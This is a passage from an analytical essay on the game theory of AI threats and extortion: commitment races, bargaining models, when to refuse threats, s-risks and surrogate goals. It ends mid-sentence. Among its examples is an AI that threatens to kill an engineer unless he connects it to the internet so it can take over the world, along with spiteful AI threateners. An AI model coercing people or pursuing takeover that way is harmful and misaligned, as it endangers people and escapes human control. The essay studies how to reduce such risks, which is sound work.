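Suppose the two sides choose at the same time, each without knowing what the other has chosen. The target commits either to refuse or to yield. The threatener commits either to leave the target alone or to threaten it and punish a refusal. With the numbers from the 10/100/5 example, and the target's result first, the outcomes are:

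| | Threatener leaves the target alone | Threatener commits to threaten |
|---|---|---|
| Target commits to refuse | 0, 0 | −100, −5 |
| Target commits to yield | 0, 0 | −10, +10 |

Two of these outcomes are stable, meaning that neither side could do better by changing only its own choice. In one, the target would refuse a threat and the threatener doesn't make one. The threatener would lose 5 by making a threat, and the target would gain nothing by becoming willing to yield. In the other, the threatener makes its threat and the target yields. The target would lose 90 more by refusing, and the threatener would lose its 10 by not making the threat.

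In the table, refusing and yielding have the same result if the threatener leaves the target alone, but yielding is better by 90 if the threatener makes a threat. Game theorists say that yielding weakly dominates refusal, because it is never worse and sometimes better. A target that takes the threatener's choice as fixed should therefore yield even if it thinks the chance of a threat is only one in a thousand.

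So refusal helps only if it changes what the threatener does. It can't do that if the threatener, like the gang that threatens every firm, chooses its policy without predicting how any target will respond.

How much this matters depends on how common such threateners are. Suppose a share *m* of possible rivals have already committed to threatening everyone, while the rest study the target and threaten it only if it would yield. A target that refuses loses 100*m* on average, while one that yields loses 10 because every rival threatens it. Refusing is better if *m* is below 10%.

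As shown earlier, the threatener gains by threatening everyone as long as fewer than two thirds of targets refuse. In this example, the threatener can tolerate a much larger share of stubborn opponents than the target can. In Yudkowsky and Soares's mechanical blackmail, where a refusal ruins both sides, each can tolerate only about one stubborn opponent in a thousand.

### Why the threatener can use the same argument

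The same reasoning can support committing to refuse threats and committing to make them. A target might reason that if it would give in to a rival that has bound itself to its threat, the rival will bind itself. It might therefore commit to refusing regardless of what the rival has done, expecting a rival that notices this to leave it alone. But a threatener, as noted earlier, gains in the same way by not checking whether its targets would refuse. By this reasoning it should threaten regardless of what the target has done, because a target that notices this commitment will give in.

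DiGiovanni considers this symmetry the most important thing that optimists about bargaining overlook. The optimists expect the other side to look at their policy and choose the best response to it. But they don't choose their own policy that way, because they don't want anyone to exploit them, so they can't be very confident that the other side will.

Suppose a crime boss and a mayor each leave their decisions to a computer program that can run the other's. If the boss's program blackmails the mayor only when the mayor's program would pay, the mayor can safely refuse. If it blackmails everyone, the mayor learns from running it only that refusal will bring the harm. If each program runs the other before deciding, neither ever finishes, because the boss's program runs the mayor's, which runs the boss's again, and so on. The logic alone doesn't favour the mayor, because someone could swap the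 labels on the programs' outputs without changing how they run.

Factors outside the logic could still favour one side. Kokotajlo expects many agents to have evolved some defence against exploitation or learned one from their culture. A threatener that meets many such agents wastes resources on fights and may provoke the others to gang up on it. DiGiovanni adds that more kinds of agent will accept a fair demand than a greedy one, which makes greedy demands riskier. Kokotajlo suspects that several differences of this sort favour fairness, but he is far from confident that together they remove the problem.

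### Commitment races

If each side gains by binding itself before it learns what the other has done, both have a reason to commit quickly. *The Commitment Races problem* describes this contest among agents that choose purely by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. Kokotajlo calls such agents bullies, because they will threaten anyone who might give in and won't retaliate. He also calls them cowards, because they give in to credible threats unless they have enough reputation at stake. Among such agents, whoever commits first can largely control what the others do.

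An agent commits first if it binds itself before learning of its rival's commitment. This order can differ from the order by the clock, because each agent learns about the others in its own order and makes choices along the way. Suppose one AI starts running in 2030 and spends ten years working out what future rivals will demand and adjusting its plans to suit them. Another starts in 2040 and binds itself within a minute, before considering anyone else. The newer AI is first, because the older one has already adapted to demands like the newer one's.

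Thinking therefore becomes risky, because an AI that reasons carefully about its rivals may work out that some of them will punish any refusal, which gives it a reason to yield. An AI that stops thinking earlier avoids this but commits itself while it knows less. Everyone would be better off if they all learned more before committing, yet each gains by committing a little sooner than the rest. Becoming updateless is an extreme case, since it amounts to making many commitments at once. Kokotajlo once resolved to be updateless from then on, and he is now glad that he had no way to bind himself to it.

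In his example of a disaster, two AIs mean only to protect themselves. Each thinks about game theory, then modifies itself to resist and heavily punish anyone who bullies it. One treats a demand for more than the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution as its threshold. Many years later they meet and end up in all-out war.

The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions are two standard definitions of a fair deal. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain. Suppose the AIs are dividing 100 units of a resource, and the second has no use for more than 50. The Nash solution gives them 50 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the first about 67 and the second about 33, so that each gets two thirds of its maximum. If the first AI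 has bound itself to insist on 67 and the second to insist on 50, their claims add up to 117. They would fight over the extra 17, and each would believe it was the victim.

An AI might try to avoid this by leaving itself exceptions, such as not retaliating against a rival that follows some other reasonable standard. Kokotajlo replies that thinking of the right exceptions takes time. While listing them, the AI may realise that a certain type of rival will threaten it regardless, and a cowardly AI would then make an exception for that rival. A correction can also come too late. If a rival simulates only the first 100 steps of the AI's reasoning, noticing a mistake on step 101 doesn't help the AI.

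A reader of Kokotajlo's essay pointed out that a commitment is useless unless the other side sees it. In the game of chicken, a driver can wear a blindfold to avoid seeing the other throw away the steering wheel, and if both drivers wear one, neither has any reason to throw the wheel away. Kokotajlo answered that wearing a blindfold is also a commitment, because the driver has chosen to act on prior beliefs whatever the other driver does. If each blindfolded driver expects the other to swerve, they crash.

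### Economic models of incompatible commitments

Economists have studied such contests since the 1950s, when Schelling described bargaining as a struggle in which each side tries to convince the other that it can't retreat. *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (Crawford, 1982) turned this into a formal model, which *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta, 2011) simplified. Two players simultaneously demand shares of a pie. If the demands add up to more than the pie, each player either sticks to its demand or accepts what the other has offered. If both stick, neither gets anything. With probability *q*, a player faces a penalty for backing down that is greater than the value of the whole pie, so it is stuck with its demand. Otherwise there is no penalty. The players find out which applies only after making their demands.

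In Crawford's version, each player learns only its own cost. He found that if high costs are unlikely, every equilibrium includes some risk that the players fail to agree. Dutta found the same risk for any *q* below one half when both costs become public before the players decide whether to back down.

A short calculation for the public version shows why. Suppose both players plan to demand half, and one considers demanding nearly everything instead. If it turns out to be free to back down, it can still take its half. If it is stuck, it gets nearly everything when the other player is free and nothing when the other is stuck too. Its expected share is about

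(1 − *q*)/2 + *q*(1 − *q*),

which is more than half whenever *q* is below one half. If *q* is 30%, the greedy demand brings in 56% of the pie on average. But the other player has the same incentive, and if both make greedy demands, both are stuck 9% of the time and the whole pie is lost.

In *Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining*, Ellingsen and Miettinen (2008) let players buy a binding commitment at a small cost. They repeatedly eliminate every strategy that is certain to do worse than some other. If commitments never fail, three outcomes remain. In two, one player gets everything, and in the third, conflict is very likely. If an attempt to commit succeeds only with probability *q*, a single outcome remains, and it ends in conflict with probability *q*². Commitments that work nine times in ten would therefore lead to conflict 81% of the time.

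Less reliable commitments make conflict harder to avoid because they give each side more reason to attempt one. An attempt takes a small amount of resources, which are wasted if a rival is certain to succeed in claiming everything. If the rival might fail, the attempt offers a chance of winning and risks little more than those resources, since giving in to a rival who claims everything yields nothing anyway. *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* notes that the result also depends on timing, because the players can try to commit only before negotiations begin. AIs that fix their policies before they meet would be in that position.

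These models apply better to two AIs that each claim most of a shared gain than to extortion. A target of extortion is far worse off if it clashes with the threatener than if it gives in, so it has no reason to refuse on the small chance that the threatener's commitment fails. It would refuse only to influence the threatener.

Even in disputes over how to divide a pie, conflict becomes less likely if the cost of backing down can take intermediate values. Dutta studied players who learn these costs almost exactly before deciding whether to concede. A greedier demand leaves the opponent less to gain by conceding, so the opponent is more likely to stick to its own demand. This discourages greed, and if both players face the same uncertain cost, they always reach agreement.

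Players can also do better if bargaining continues after a clash. *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2023) models players who make new demands each round and face a larger penalty the further they back down. If they never settle into a pattern that both would want to renegotiate, they agree immediately. The harsher the penalties for backing down, the closer their agreement comes to the Kalai solution, which keeps the two sides' gains in a fixed ratio. In *Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014), commitments lapse at random times. The negotiators begin with incompatible demands and agree once one side's commitment has lapsed. The terms are more equal if commitments lapse quickly. An AI that has permanently rewritten its own code can neither accept a penalty for backing down nor wait for its commitment to lapse.

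Human players are less aggressive than the theory suggests. Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, asked pairs of people to divide 12 euros. One player proposed a split and the other could reject it, in which case the proposer got 2 euros and the responder nothing. In one version, the responder could first commit irrevocably to rejecting anything below a certain amount. A purely selfish responder should have insisted on 10 euros, but most asked for about half.

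In another version both players could commit simultaneously. Although waiting weakly dominated committing for the proposers, just as yielding weakly dominates refusal in the table above, they still committed, again to about half. By the later rounds, pairs in both versions were losing almost no money to failed bargains, while pairs who couldn't commit still lost a significant amount. Evidently, irrevocable commitments made without knowing the other side's can be harmless when both sides think of the same fair split, whereas Kokotajlo's two AIs go to war because they don't think of the same one.

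### Whether capable agents would race

Yudkowsky thinks that commitment races happen only between agents that behave foolishly when they meet a rival that seems committed. He would accept an unfair demand with a probability just low enough to make it unprofitable, and a rival can't escape this by committing earlier. He distrusts any theory in which whoever commits first gets $9 out of $10, especially if that agent has less computing power. He had a similar distrust of the standard conclusion that two rational players will betray each other in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, which led him to invent timeless decision theory, a forerunner of FDT.

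DiGiovanni doubts that success in the prisoner's dilemma is much evidence about bargaining. In the dilemma, both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual betrayal and only need a way to reach it. Programs that read each other's code can do so by each cooperating only if the other does. In bargaining, each side wants a different agreement, and greater ability may just make each better at pressing for its own.

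Kokotajlo agrees with Yudkowsky that truly rational agents would probably cope, but he is less sure that people will build them. If asked today what rationality is, experts would offer causal decision theory, evidential decision theory or standard game theory, and an AI built on any of these could get caught in a commitment race. An AI might also adopt such ideas early in its development and bind itself before it knew better. He is still hopeful, partly because an AI could avoid thinking about what hostile rivals might commit to until it had found a good bargaining strategy.

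Wei Dai is more doubtful. He has thought about the problem on and off since 2009 without much progress, and he says others got stuck at roughly the same point. Yudkowsky described what he would do in one particular game, but Dai doesn't know how to turn that into a decision theory, even informally. He finds it plausible that there is no neat solution, and that agents will try to win races by being as clever as they can, or will mix racing with trade. Yudkowsky replied that he didn't know how to resolve the underlying issue either, and had only described properties that a solution would need.

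Dai also questions Kokotajlo's optimism about AI. People often give in to threats, and AIs that learn from people or defer to them may do no better. The consequences could be worse than those of human extortion, because a rival could demand that its victim build an AI loyal to the rival and let that AI take over. Kokotajlo answers, much as Jenkins does, that governments can keep kidnapping rare even where families would pay. He expects AIs to set up something similar, though he too worries about threats unlike any that humans have faced.

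Martín Soto, who has studied updateless reasoning, extends the symmetry argument to standards of fairness. Suppose an agent follows Yudkowsky's rule and treats $5 out of $10 as fair. A rival that thinks it deserves $7 could inspect the agent's standard and punish the agent more the further that standard is from its own. If the agent responds to this incentive, its standard will move towards the rival's. Soto sees no general reason why trying to shape a rival's incentives should work better than adapting to the rival's attempt to shape one's own.

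Yudkowsky denied that superintelligences would compete over who could reason at the higher level, and said he would refuse any offer below $9 from a rival that tried. Soto replied that refusing to reward such contests is itself a view about fairness, and asked why most superintelligences should share it. He also doubted that greater intelligence makes agreement easier. A smarter program can beat a human at the board game Go more easily, but not a copy of itself. Likewise, smarter agents would find better ways both to cooperate and to take a little more for themselves.

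Soto and DiGiovanni both trace the danger to what agents believe when they commit. DiGiovanni points out that two updateless agents that each refuse to be swayed by the other's demand are back to playing a simultaneous game of chicken. Each goes straight if it was confident enough that the other would swerve, and nothing ensures that they started with the same expectations.

The same thing can happen in the 10/100/5 example. Suppose the target believes that only 5% of rivals have already bound themselves to threaten everyone. It expects to lose 5 by refusing and 10 by yielding, so it commits to refuse. Suppose the threatener believes that 30% of targets have already bound themselves to refuse and that the rest will give in. It expects to gain 5.5 by committing to threaten, so it does. Each makes the better choice given its beliefs, but together they lose 105 units.

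Yudkowsky objects that an updateless agent has no reason to fear information, because it responds to whatever it learns as its earlier self would have wanted. Soto accepts this but says that the earlier self still had to decide, before knowing the facts, which of them should influence its behaviour. An agent that began by expecting most rivals to back down might have decided to ignore all evidence that a particular rival wouldn't. It could then go ahead even after learning that it was wrong about that rival.

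A shared decision theory might not help either. DiGiovanni notes that two AIs could use the same theory and still model the situation differently or focus on different evidence about each other. AIs that learned to bargain against different opponents could also have learned different lessons.

Yudkowsky has suggested a procedure for agents that disagree about fairness. Each agent makes a series of offers, starting with the deal it considers fair. Each new offer is a little worse for both sides, until the two series meet. DiGiovanni imagines a misaligned AI that is confident a friendly AI will back down from a fight. If the misaligned AI joins the procedure, the friendly AI will know there is no risk of a fight and may demand more than it otherwise would. The misaligned AI therefore refuses to join. The friendly AI could promise not to raise its demand, but it would have to prove what it would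 have demanded without the procedure.

DiGiovanni still expects intelligent agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases. He thinks an AI probably wouldn't commit to punishing every refusal unless it had extreme values and little to lose. In the running example, though, the target does better to yield even if only one rival in ten has made that commitment.

### An attempt to show that the problem is easy

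An online forum post from April 2025 argued that a superintelligence could easily solve the problem because nothing forces it to commit quickly. It only has to commit before it reads its rival's commitment, and before its reasoning becomes too long for rivals to simulate. It can therefore work out a sensible commitment, bind itself, and then look at what the other side has done.

Two sensible commitments may still clash slightly, so the post also proposed a way to limit the damage. Suppose two AIs each commit to taking a certain share of a pie. If both claim 49%, there is no conflict. If both claim 51%, each destroys whatever the other takes above 49%. Each then destroys a further half a percentage point of the other's share for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. Each penalty increases the other AI's shortfall, which leads to further penalties, until both sides end up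 with 47%. Without the second penalty, an AI could claim 70% in the hope that the other would give in, and would lose nothing if it was wrong.

The damage grows quickly as the claims get larger. If both sides claim *d*%, the rule leaves each with (200 − 3*d*)%, which is 35% when both claim 55% but only 2% when both claim 66%. The proposal therefore depends on the two AIs guessing each other's claims fairly accurately, which the author thought superintelligences would do.

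The author partly retracted the argument within days. On 13 April the author gave it a 75% chance of working, worrying that an AI deciding what to commit to might accidentally imagine its rival accurately enough to become open to the rival's threats. Three days later the author noted the possibly fatal flaw mentioned earlier, about rivals that turn themselves into rocks. The author still thought the penalties might stop a small clash from turning into a disaster, but no longer thought that resisting such rivals was easy.

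Even the surviving part of the proposal applies only to some kinds of extortion, because its penalties destroy a few points at a time. A threatener that can delete stored data or leak it gradually could scale its punishment this way, but one that threatens to kill a hostage couldn't.

### Delaying commitments so that agents can withdraw them

Another proposal would let agents withdraw a commitment before it becomes binding. Agents would register their commitments with a shared system, such as the Ethereum network or a powerful international body, which would record when each one arrived. A commitment would become binding only after a fixed delay, during which the agent would submit a sealed decision to confirm or withdraw it. The agent would reveal that decision once the deadline had passed. It could make the decision depend on what happened to commitments with earlier deadlines, but normally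 not on those with later ones.

In the proposal's example, Alice and Bob play chicken with a delay of one minute. Alice commits to going straight one second after the start. Bob does the same a second later, before he has seen her move. In the ordinary game they would crash and each lose 100. Under the protocol, Bob submits a sealed decision to withdraw if Alice confirms. Alice confirms and gains 10, while Bob swerves and loses 20. Another rule lets them replace this hasty result with a deal they both prefer.

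The decisions must be secret, because otherwise the players would race to announce that they had confirmed. The protocol therefore lets anyone who learns a decision early cancel the commitment. If Alice showed Bob that she had confirmed, he could cancel her move.

The protocol settles a clash in favour of whoever has the earlier registration time. This could help a target of extortion, which might register a general refusal policy on its first day of operation, before anyone had a reason to threaten it. A later threatener could then withdraw its threat if the refusal stood. But a threatener could just as easily register a general promise to punish refusers before the target existed. The game would still have the same two stable outcomes, and the registration date would determine which one occurred.

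The proposal has known loopholes. An agent could hand its decision to a trusted go-between, which would submit it in secret, making the agent's public announcements believable before the deadline. An agent could also ignore a rival's earlier commitment in order to build a reputation for ruthlessness. The hardest part may be getting agents to use the system, since an AI that can bind itself by editing its own code doesn't need it. An AI that expects to win races also has good reason to stay out, so the proposal recommends signing up the most important players early, before they know who would have the advantage.

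## Estimating the harm from threats carried out anyway

Even if agents could withdraw hasty commitments, a refusal policy would sometimes fail to deter threats, and someone would then suffer the threatened harm. Whether the policy is worth adopting depends on how often this happens and how bad the harm is.

### Comparing refusal with yielding

Let *t* be the number of threats a year that an agent would receive if it always yielded, and *p* the number it would receive if it always refused. Let *D* be what each demand costs and *H* the harm from each carried-out threat. If threateners always punish refusal, yielding costs *tD* a year on average and refusing costs *pH*. Refusing is better if

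*pH* < *tD*,

which is the earlier test for predictors, *p*/*t* < *D*/*H*, with yearly rates in place of probabilities.

In the 10/100/5 example, where the limit is a tenth, suppose an agent would receive 20 threats a year if it yielded and one a year if it refused. It would lose 200 units a year by yielding and 100 by refusing, so it should refuse. If the harm were a thousand times the demand, *p* would have to stay below a thousandth of *t*. Refusing would then be better for this agent only if fewer than one threat were carried out every 50 years.

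This version assumes that refusal always brings the harm and that yielding always prevents it. Some threateners bluff, and some take the payment and do the damage anyway. If threateners carry out a share *s* of the threats that the agent refuses and a share *e* of those it gives in to, refusing is better if

*spH* < *t*(*D* + *eH*).

Yielding can also fail when the agent faces more demands than it can meet. *Factors of extortion scenarios* describes a "threat auction", in which several extorters outbid one another with ever larger threats against the same target. Some of the extorters whose demands go unmet may well follow through. The essay tentatively suggests that such auctions probably wouldn't benefit the extorters, since a target facing many threats has more reason to refuse them all.

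Even a small failure rate matters when the harm is large. The table assumes that threateners always punish refusal.

| Harm as a multiple of the demand | Threats a refuser can afford for every 1,000 a yielder receives, if yielding always works | The same, if yielding fails 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 110 |
| 100 | 10 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 11 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 10 |

In the bottom row, the size of the demand hardly matters any more, so the better policy is the one that leads to fewer carried-out threats.

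Experience can't easily show that *p* is low enough. Suppose an agent known to refuse has been through 100 situations in which a yielder would have been threatened, and nobody has threatened it. At the usual 95% confidence level, this rules out only values of *p* above about 3% of *t*. That is enough if the harm is ten times the demand. If the harm is a thousand times the demand, the agent needs about 3,000 such situations without a single threat, and it risks suffering the harm while it gathers this evidence.

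### Where the remaining threats come from

Some threateners will wrongly predict that their target will give in, like the bomb's owner on Parfit's island, who forgot that his companion now ignored threats. Others will have committed themselves to carrying out their threats before they learned of the policy.

A rival may also know about the policy but doubt that it is real. The rival might then test the target by carrying out part of the threat, which *Factors of extortion scenarios* lists as a way to show commitment. The target would suffer some of the harm even if the rival eventually believed the policy was real and gave up.

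Baumann also warns that refusal may itself provoke punishment. Because the policy deprives threateners of gains, they have a reason to hurt agents that adopt it, to discourage others from doing the same. He doesn't consider this a decisive objection, and such punishment would also have downsides for the threateners, but it would harm what the agent originally cared about.

Spite makes a threatener more willing to follow through, and AI systems could well be spiteful. DiGiovanni, in *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, suggests that selection pressures like those that made humans vengeful could do the same to AI systems. The Center on Long-Term Risk has a research agenda on how spitefulness, sadism and punitiveness emerge in language models. Spite affects the inequality only if yielding would have appeased it. If a rival would do the harm whatever the target did, that harm adds the same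 amount to both sides.

Finally, accidents can cause harm. A message announcing the policy may arrive late, or the target's classifier may misclassify a warning as a threat, leading the target to refuse an offer it should have accepted. A threatener that has automated its punishment, as in Yudkowsky and Soares's mechanical blackmail, can't stop the punishment when it notices a mistake.

Suppose, with invented figures, that for every 1,000 threats a yielder receives, a refuser still receives 40, or 4%: 5 from wrong predictions, 20 from doubt, 10 from rivals that had already bound themselves, 3 from spite and 2 from accidents. Refusal is then clearly better if the harm is ten times the demand, but clearly worse if the harm is a thousand times the demand and yielding reliably prevents it. Perfect inspection might remove the wrong predictions and the doubt, but 15 threats would remain. To receive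 fewer than one threat per 1,000, the agent would have to bring every source below that level, including accidents, which greater credibility does little to prevent.

### Why the harm could dwarf the demand

A threat to destroy things can take no more than the target has. In one of DiGiovanni's examples, two AIs are negotiating over the values of a successor. One demands a 50% share for its own values. The other demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device otherwise. If the first AI regards half as its due, it would lose 30 percentage points by giving in and 50 if the device were triggered. Even though the device destroys everything, the first AI would lose less than twice as much from it as from giving in.

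The ratio rises if the threatener asks for less. If the threatener demanded one percentage point, backed by the same device, the threatened harm would be fifty times the demand. But the harm is still limited, because an outcome with nothing in it is only as bad as losing everything good.

Creating something the target hates has no such ceiling. *Convergence and Compromise*, an August 2025 essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, examines whether groups with different values could bargain their way to a future that each considers very good. It treats threats as one of the main ways this could go wrong. It gives less weight to threats to destroy what a group values, or to withhold something good, because a threatener can usually get more leverage with the same resources by threatening to cause a specific harm.

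Threateners also choose which threats to make. *Factors of extortion scenarios* argues that extortion works well only if the threat hurts the target much more than the threatener, and the threatener has much to gain and little to lose. Alice's button destroys $20 of Bob's money for every dollar it costs her. A superintelligent extorter could presumably search far more ways of doing harm and find some with much higher ratios. The threats an AI receives would then be worse than we would expect from a typical conflict.

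A small literature on suffering risks, or s-risks, covers how much suffering such an extorter could create. S-risks are risks of suffering on a cosmically significant scale. DiGiovanni gives several reasons to think advanced AI makes them possible. Settling space would give civilisations access to far more resources than Earth has. Software is easy to copy, so digital minds could outnumber all the humans and animals alive now. On some theories of consciousness these minds could suffer, though philosophers dispute this. AI systems could also pursue large goals consistently and without human help.

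He cites factory farming as a precedent. The meat industry killed at least 10 billion land animals a year in the 1970s and about 70 billion a year by 2020. Most of the animals' suffering was a side effect of producing meat. An AI could cause suffering deliberately, without wanting it for its own sake, if suffering helped it achieve its goals, as it would in extortion.

DiGiovanni also says that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than human extinction. They can still matter in the inequality, because *H* is an average over all the threats an agent might face. If 999 carried-out threats in 1,000 do 100 units of harm and the last does a million, the average harm is about 1,100. With a demand of 10, *p* must then stay below about 0.9% of *t*, compared with 10% if every carried-out threat did 100 units of harm.

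An agent that refuses ordinary threats but gives in to catastrophic ones would have to keep this exception secret. A rival that learned of it would know to make catastrophic threats, the kind the agent most wants to avoid.

Estimates of the probability of such threats are still very rough. Forethought notes that there is little public writing on the subject, partly because researchers are reluctant to publish work that could make people more likely to use threats.

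### Harm to third parties

When a threat is carried out, the harm often falls on someone other than the agent that refused. In an example from *Convergence and Compromise*, Bob cares a lot about the mistreatment of animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless Bob hands over resources, which she will use for things he doesn't value at all. Whether he gives in or refuses, Bob will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without Alice. But if he refuses and she carries out the threat, the animals bear most of the harm.

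An AI that acts for humans would be in Bob's position. Its designers need to know what it cares about to estimate *t* and *p*, because that determines which threats it attracts. But to judge whether refusal is right, they should base *H* on the harm to the victims, even if the AI gives those victims little weight.

Refusal may still be good for such victims as a group, if it prevents enough threats. But the animals that Alice mistreats get nothing in return, while Bob keeps his money. DiGiovanni mentions a relevant principle, which Gloor calls "minimal morality". Roughly, the principle is that people have a responsibility, whatever they think about the value of different lives, to avoid foreseeable risks of extremely bad outcomes for others who get no compensating benefit. A refusal policy that exposes outsiders to such a risk needs a stronger defence than one that exposes only the agent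 that adopts it.

Yielding can hurt third parties too. *Factors of extortion scenarios* describes an AI that wants internet access so that it can take over the world. It demands that Bob, an engineer on the project, connect it, and says that if he refuses, it will find another way to take over and then kill him. Bob doesn't want the AI to take over, but he cares much more about his own survival. *D* is therefore small and *H* enormous for him, while for everyone else *D* is the loss of control over the world and *H* is one man's death. If Bob estimates *D* and *H* by his own interests alone, he will probably yield, and the result would be a disaster.

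How many others care about the victims also affects *p*. If several powerful agents value the same thing, an extorter that harms it may have to face all of them, so it has a good reason to pick another target. The victims most at risk are those that one agent cares about and nearly everyone else ignores. *Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests that people could protect them by condemning extortion regardless of its target.

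### How moral views change the numbers

The same physical event can have very different values of *H* on different moral views. DiGiovanni distinguishes views on which great goods can make up for suffering, such as classical utilitarianism, from suffering-focused views, which give priority to preventing suffering. Some suffering-focused views give suffering extra weight, so an act that increases it is acceptable only if it also produces much more good. Others give lexical priority to preventing certain forms of intense suffering, so no amount of other goods can outweigh that suffering.

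Suppose an extorter threatens to inflict 100 units of suffering on third parties unless the target gives up 10 units of resources, which the target would have used to make people happy.

| Moral view | Value of *H* | Value of *D* | *p* must stay below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goods and suffering weigh equally | 100 | 10 | a tenth of *t* |
| Suffering weighs 100 times as much | 10,000 | 10 | a thousandth of *t* |
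| Preventing suffering has lexical priority | more than any amount of goods | 0, unless losing the resources leads to more suffering | the rate of carried-out threats that yielding would lead to |

Refusal can still be the better choice on a lexical view (the bottom row) if giving in strengthens an extorter that goes on to cause more suffering, or takes away resources that the target would have used to prevent suffering.

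How the target would have used the resources also matters on other views. Many people accept the Asymmetry, the view that creating a miserable life is bad but creating a happy one is at best neutral. On this view, losing the 10 units does no harm if the target would have spent them on creating happy people, but the loss counts in full if it would have spent them on people who already exist.

*Convergence and Compromise* applies similar arithmetic to the whole future. Suppose carrying out threats uses 1% of all resources and the other 99% produce good things. If goods and bads weigh equally, the future is worth 99 − 1 = 98% of what it could have been. If bads weigh 100 times as much, it is worth 99 − 100 = −1%, which is worse than an empty universe. Bads could also outweigh goods without having extra moral weight, if the same amount of resources produces more bads than goods.

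The essay also covers views that set an upper limit on how good a future can be. If such a view adds goods and bads together and doesn't weight bads heavily, a rich civilisation's future could still be close to the best possible even if some threats were carried out. Other views total goods and bads separately, so once goods reach their limit, further goods can't make up for the bads. If bads have an equally large limit, a very large future would probably reach both limits and have a net value of zero at most.

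These calculations assume the 1% figure, so they show how much a small number of carried-out threats could matter, not how many to expect. They explain why Forethought thinks preventing such threats deserves great effort, even when it takes a lot of resources. Forethought is unsure whether the law could prevent them. Courts already punish threats of violence, but existing legal systems don't rule out every threat that would destroy value, and groups with different values might not agree on a system that did.

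Someone who is unsure which moral view is right can't just use the one that seems most likely. Suppose a designer is 90% confident that suffering and goods weigh equally and 10% confident that suffering weighs 100 times as much. The average weight is 10.9, so in the example *p* would have to stay below about 1/109 of *t*, rather than the 1/10 that follows from the likelier view. This calculation assumes that both views can be measured on a common scale, which is disputed. DiGiovanni reports another approach, favouring actions that are good according to a wide range of views. Severe suffering is bad according to most views, but they differ on which good things are worth having.

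### The cost of yielding again and again

So far *t* has been a fixed number, but it depends on what the agent does. Each payment gives the extorter more resources to threaten the agent and shows that the agent pays.

For such reasons, *Factors of extortion scenarios* doubts that the American government should pay terrorists $1 million for a captured journalist, even if the government values her life at far more. The essay favours never paying in this case, for practical reasons rather than on principle.

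To include such effects, let *t* count only the demands that would have come anyway, and suppose that each payment leads to *r* further demands on average. If *r* is below 1, one initial demand leads to 1/(1 − *r*) payments in all, and refusing is better if

*pH* < *tD*/(1 − *r*).

If *r* is 0.5, the agent pays twice for each initial demand. If *r* is 0.9, it pays ten times and loses 100 units in the 10/100/5 example, as much as from one carried-out threat. Refusing is then better if it reduces the number of initial threats at all.

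Stronger extorters may also ask for more each time. Suppose *r* is 0.8, so that an initial demand leads to five payments on average. If each new demand is 20% larger than the last, the expected total rises from 5*D* to 25*D*, since 0.8 × 1.2 = 0.96 and 1/(1 − 0.96) = 25. Giving in to a demand for 10 units then leads to an expected total loss of 250, so the agent would have done better to accept the loss of 100.

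This is the best argument for refusal, and it also has a moral side. Forethought suggests that people with good values may be less willing to make threats. They could therefore lose most of their resources to extorters, along with much of their influence over the future, even if nobody ever carried out a threat. The payments could also fund threats against others, and the agent's own *D* does not include the harm to them.

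When the harm is extreme, the prospect of repeated demands isn't enough to show that refusing is better. If each payment leads to at least one further demand of the same size, the agent eventually loses everything it owns, but no more. Suppose it owns 1,000 units. When *H* is 100, refusing is better unless the agent expects ten or more carried-out threats over its whole existence. When *H* is a million, a chance of just over one in 1,000 of a single carried-out threat is worse than losing everything, provided that paying would have prevented it. An agent that has paid out everything can't be sure of that, because the next extorter may not believe that the agent has nothing left.

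## Setting up and testing a surrogate goal

A surrogate goal can remove the extreme harm that makes refusal so risky, but only if threateners target it. The designer therefore has to make the surrogate a better target than the AI's original goals, while keeping threats about as attractive as before and without disrupting the AI's ordinary work.

### Choosing the outcome

The surrogate outcome should hardly ever occur unless someone causes it deliberately. An AI with a surrogate goal of preventing something common, such as power cuts, would waste time on it. Baumann's platinum sphere is rare enough, and he suggests adding a particular temperature or an irregular shape to make it rarer still.

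The outcome should also be unrelated to the original goal. If Alice's surrogate goal were to prevent murder, Bob could violate both her goals by killing her. Even if the goals are unrelated, he might threaten both to kill her and to make the sphere, because a bigger threat puts more pressure on her. Caring more about the sphere than about her life would not protect her from this combined threat.

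Baumann's remedy is to make Alice regard bigger spheres as worse, so that Bob can strengthen his threat by announcing a bigger one. This has a drawback if the original goal has a natural limit. Alice has only one life to lose, so a sphere of unlimited size lets Bob make a worse threat, by her amended values, than he could before, and he may then demand more.

Surrogate goals are harder to set up when several agents care about the same thing. Suppose Alice's relatives also want her to live, and each adopts a different surrogate goal. Bob may go back to threatening Alice's life, because that puts pressure on the whole family, while a threat to make her sphere puts pressure only on her. A shared surrogate goal could avoid this, but agents whose goals overlap only partly may not want one, because each would then have to respond to threats that would otherwise have targeted the others. Baumann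 concludes that surrogate goals should overlap to the same degree as the original goals. He doesn't know how independent agents would agree on such a scheme, and some might gain by departing from it.

He also considers choosing an outcome that is very good by the original values, so that carrying out the threat would benefit the target. He calls this version particularly brittle. The goal would have to stay dormant until someone made a threat, so it would depend on reliable threat detection.

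### Making the surrogate slightly cheaper to threaten

The surrogate threat should be about as expensive and legally risky for the threatener as the real one. This is hard to arrange with platinum spheres, because better mining could make platinum cheap and new industrial uses could make it scarce. The legal risk may also differ, since death threats are illegal and threats to make a sphere may not be. Burning $100 is a closer match for spending $100 on hostile advertisements, but the advertisements might also bring a lawsuit. Baumann suggests a rule that picks a different surrogate for each situation, so that threatening it stays about as expensive and risky as threatening the original goal.

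Even a perfect match has a flaw. If both threats cost the same and work equally well, the threatener has no reason to prefer the surrogate. DiGiovanni's agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk deals with this through *concession equivalence*. A target's policy is α-concession-equivalent if, for any demand, the target is equally likely to give in to these two threats:

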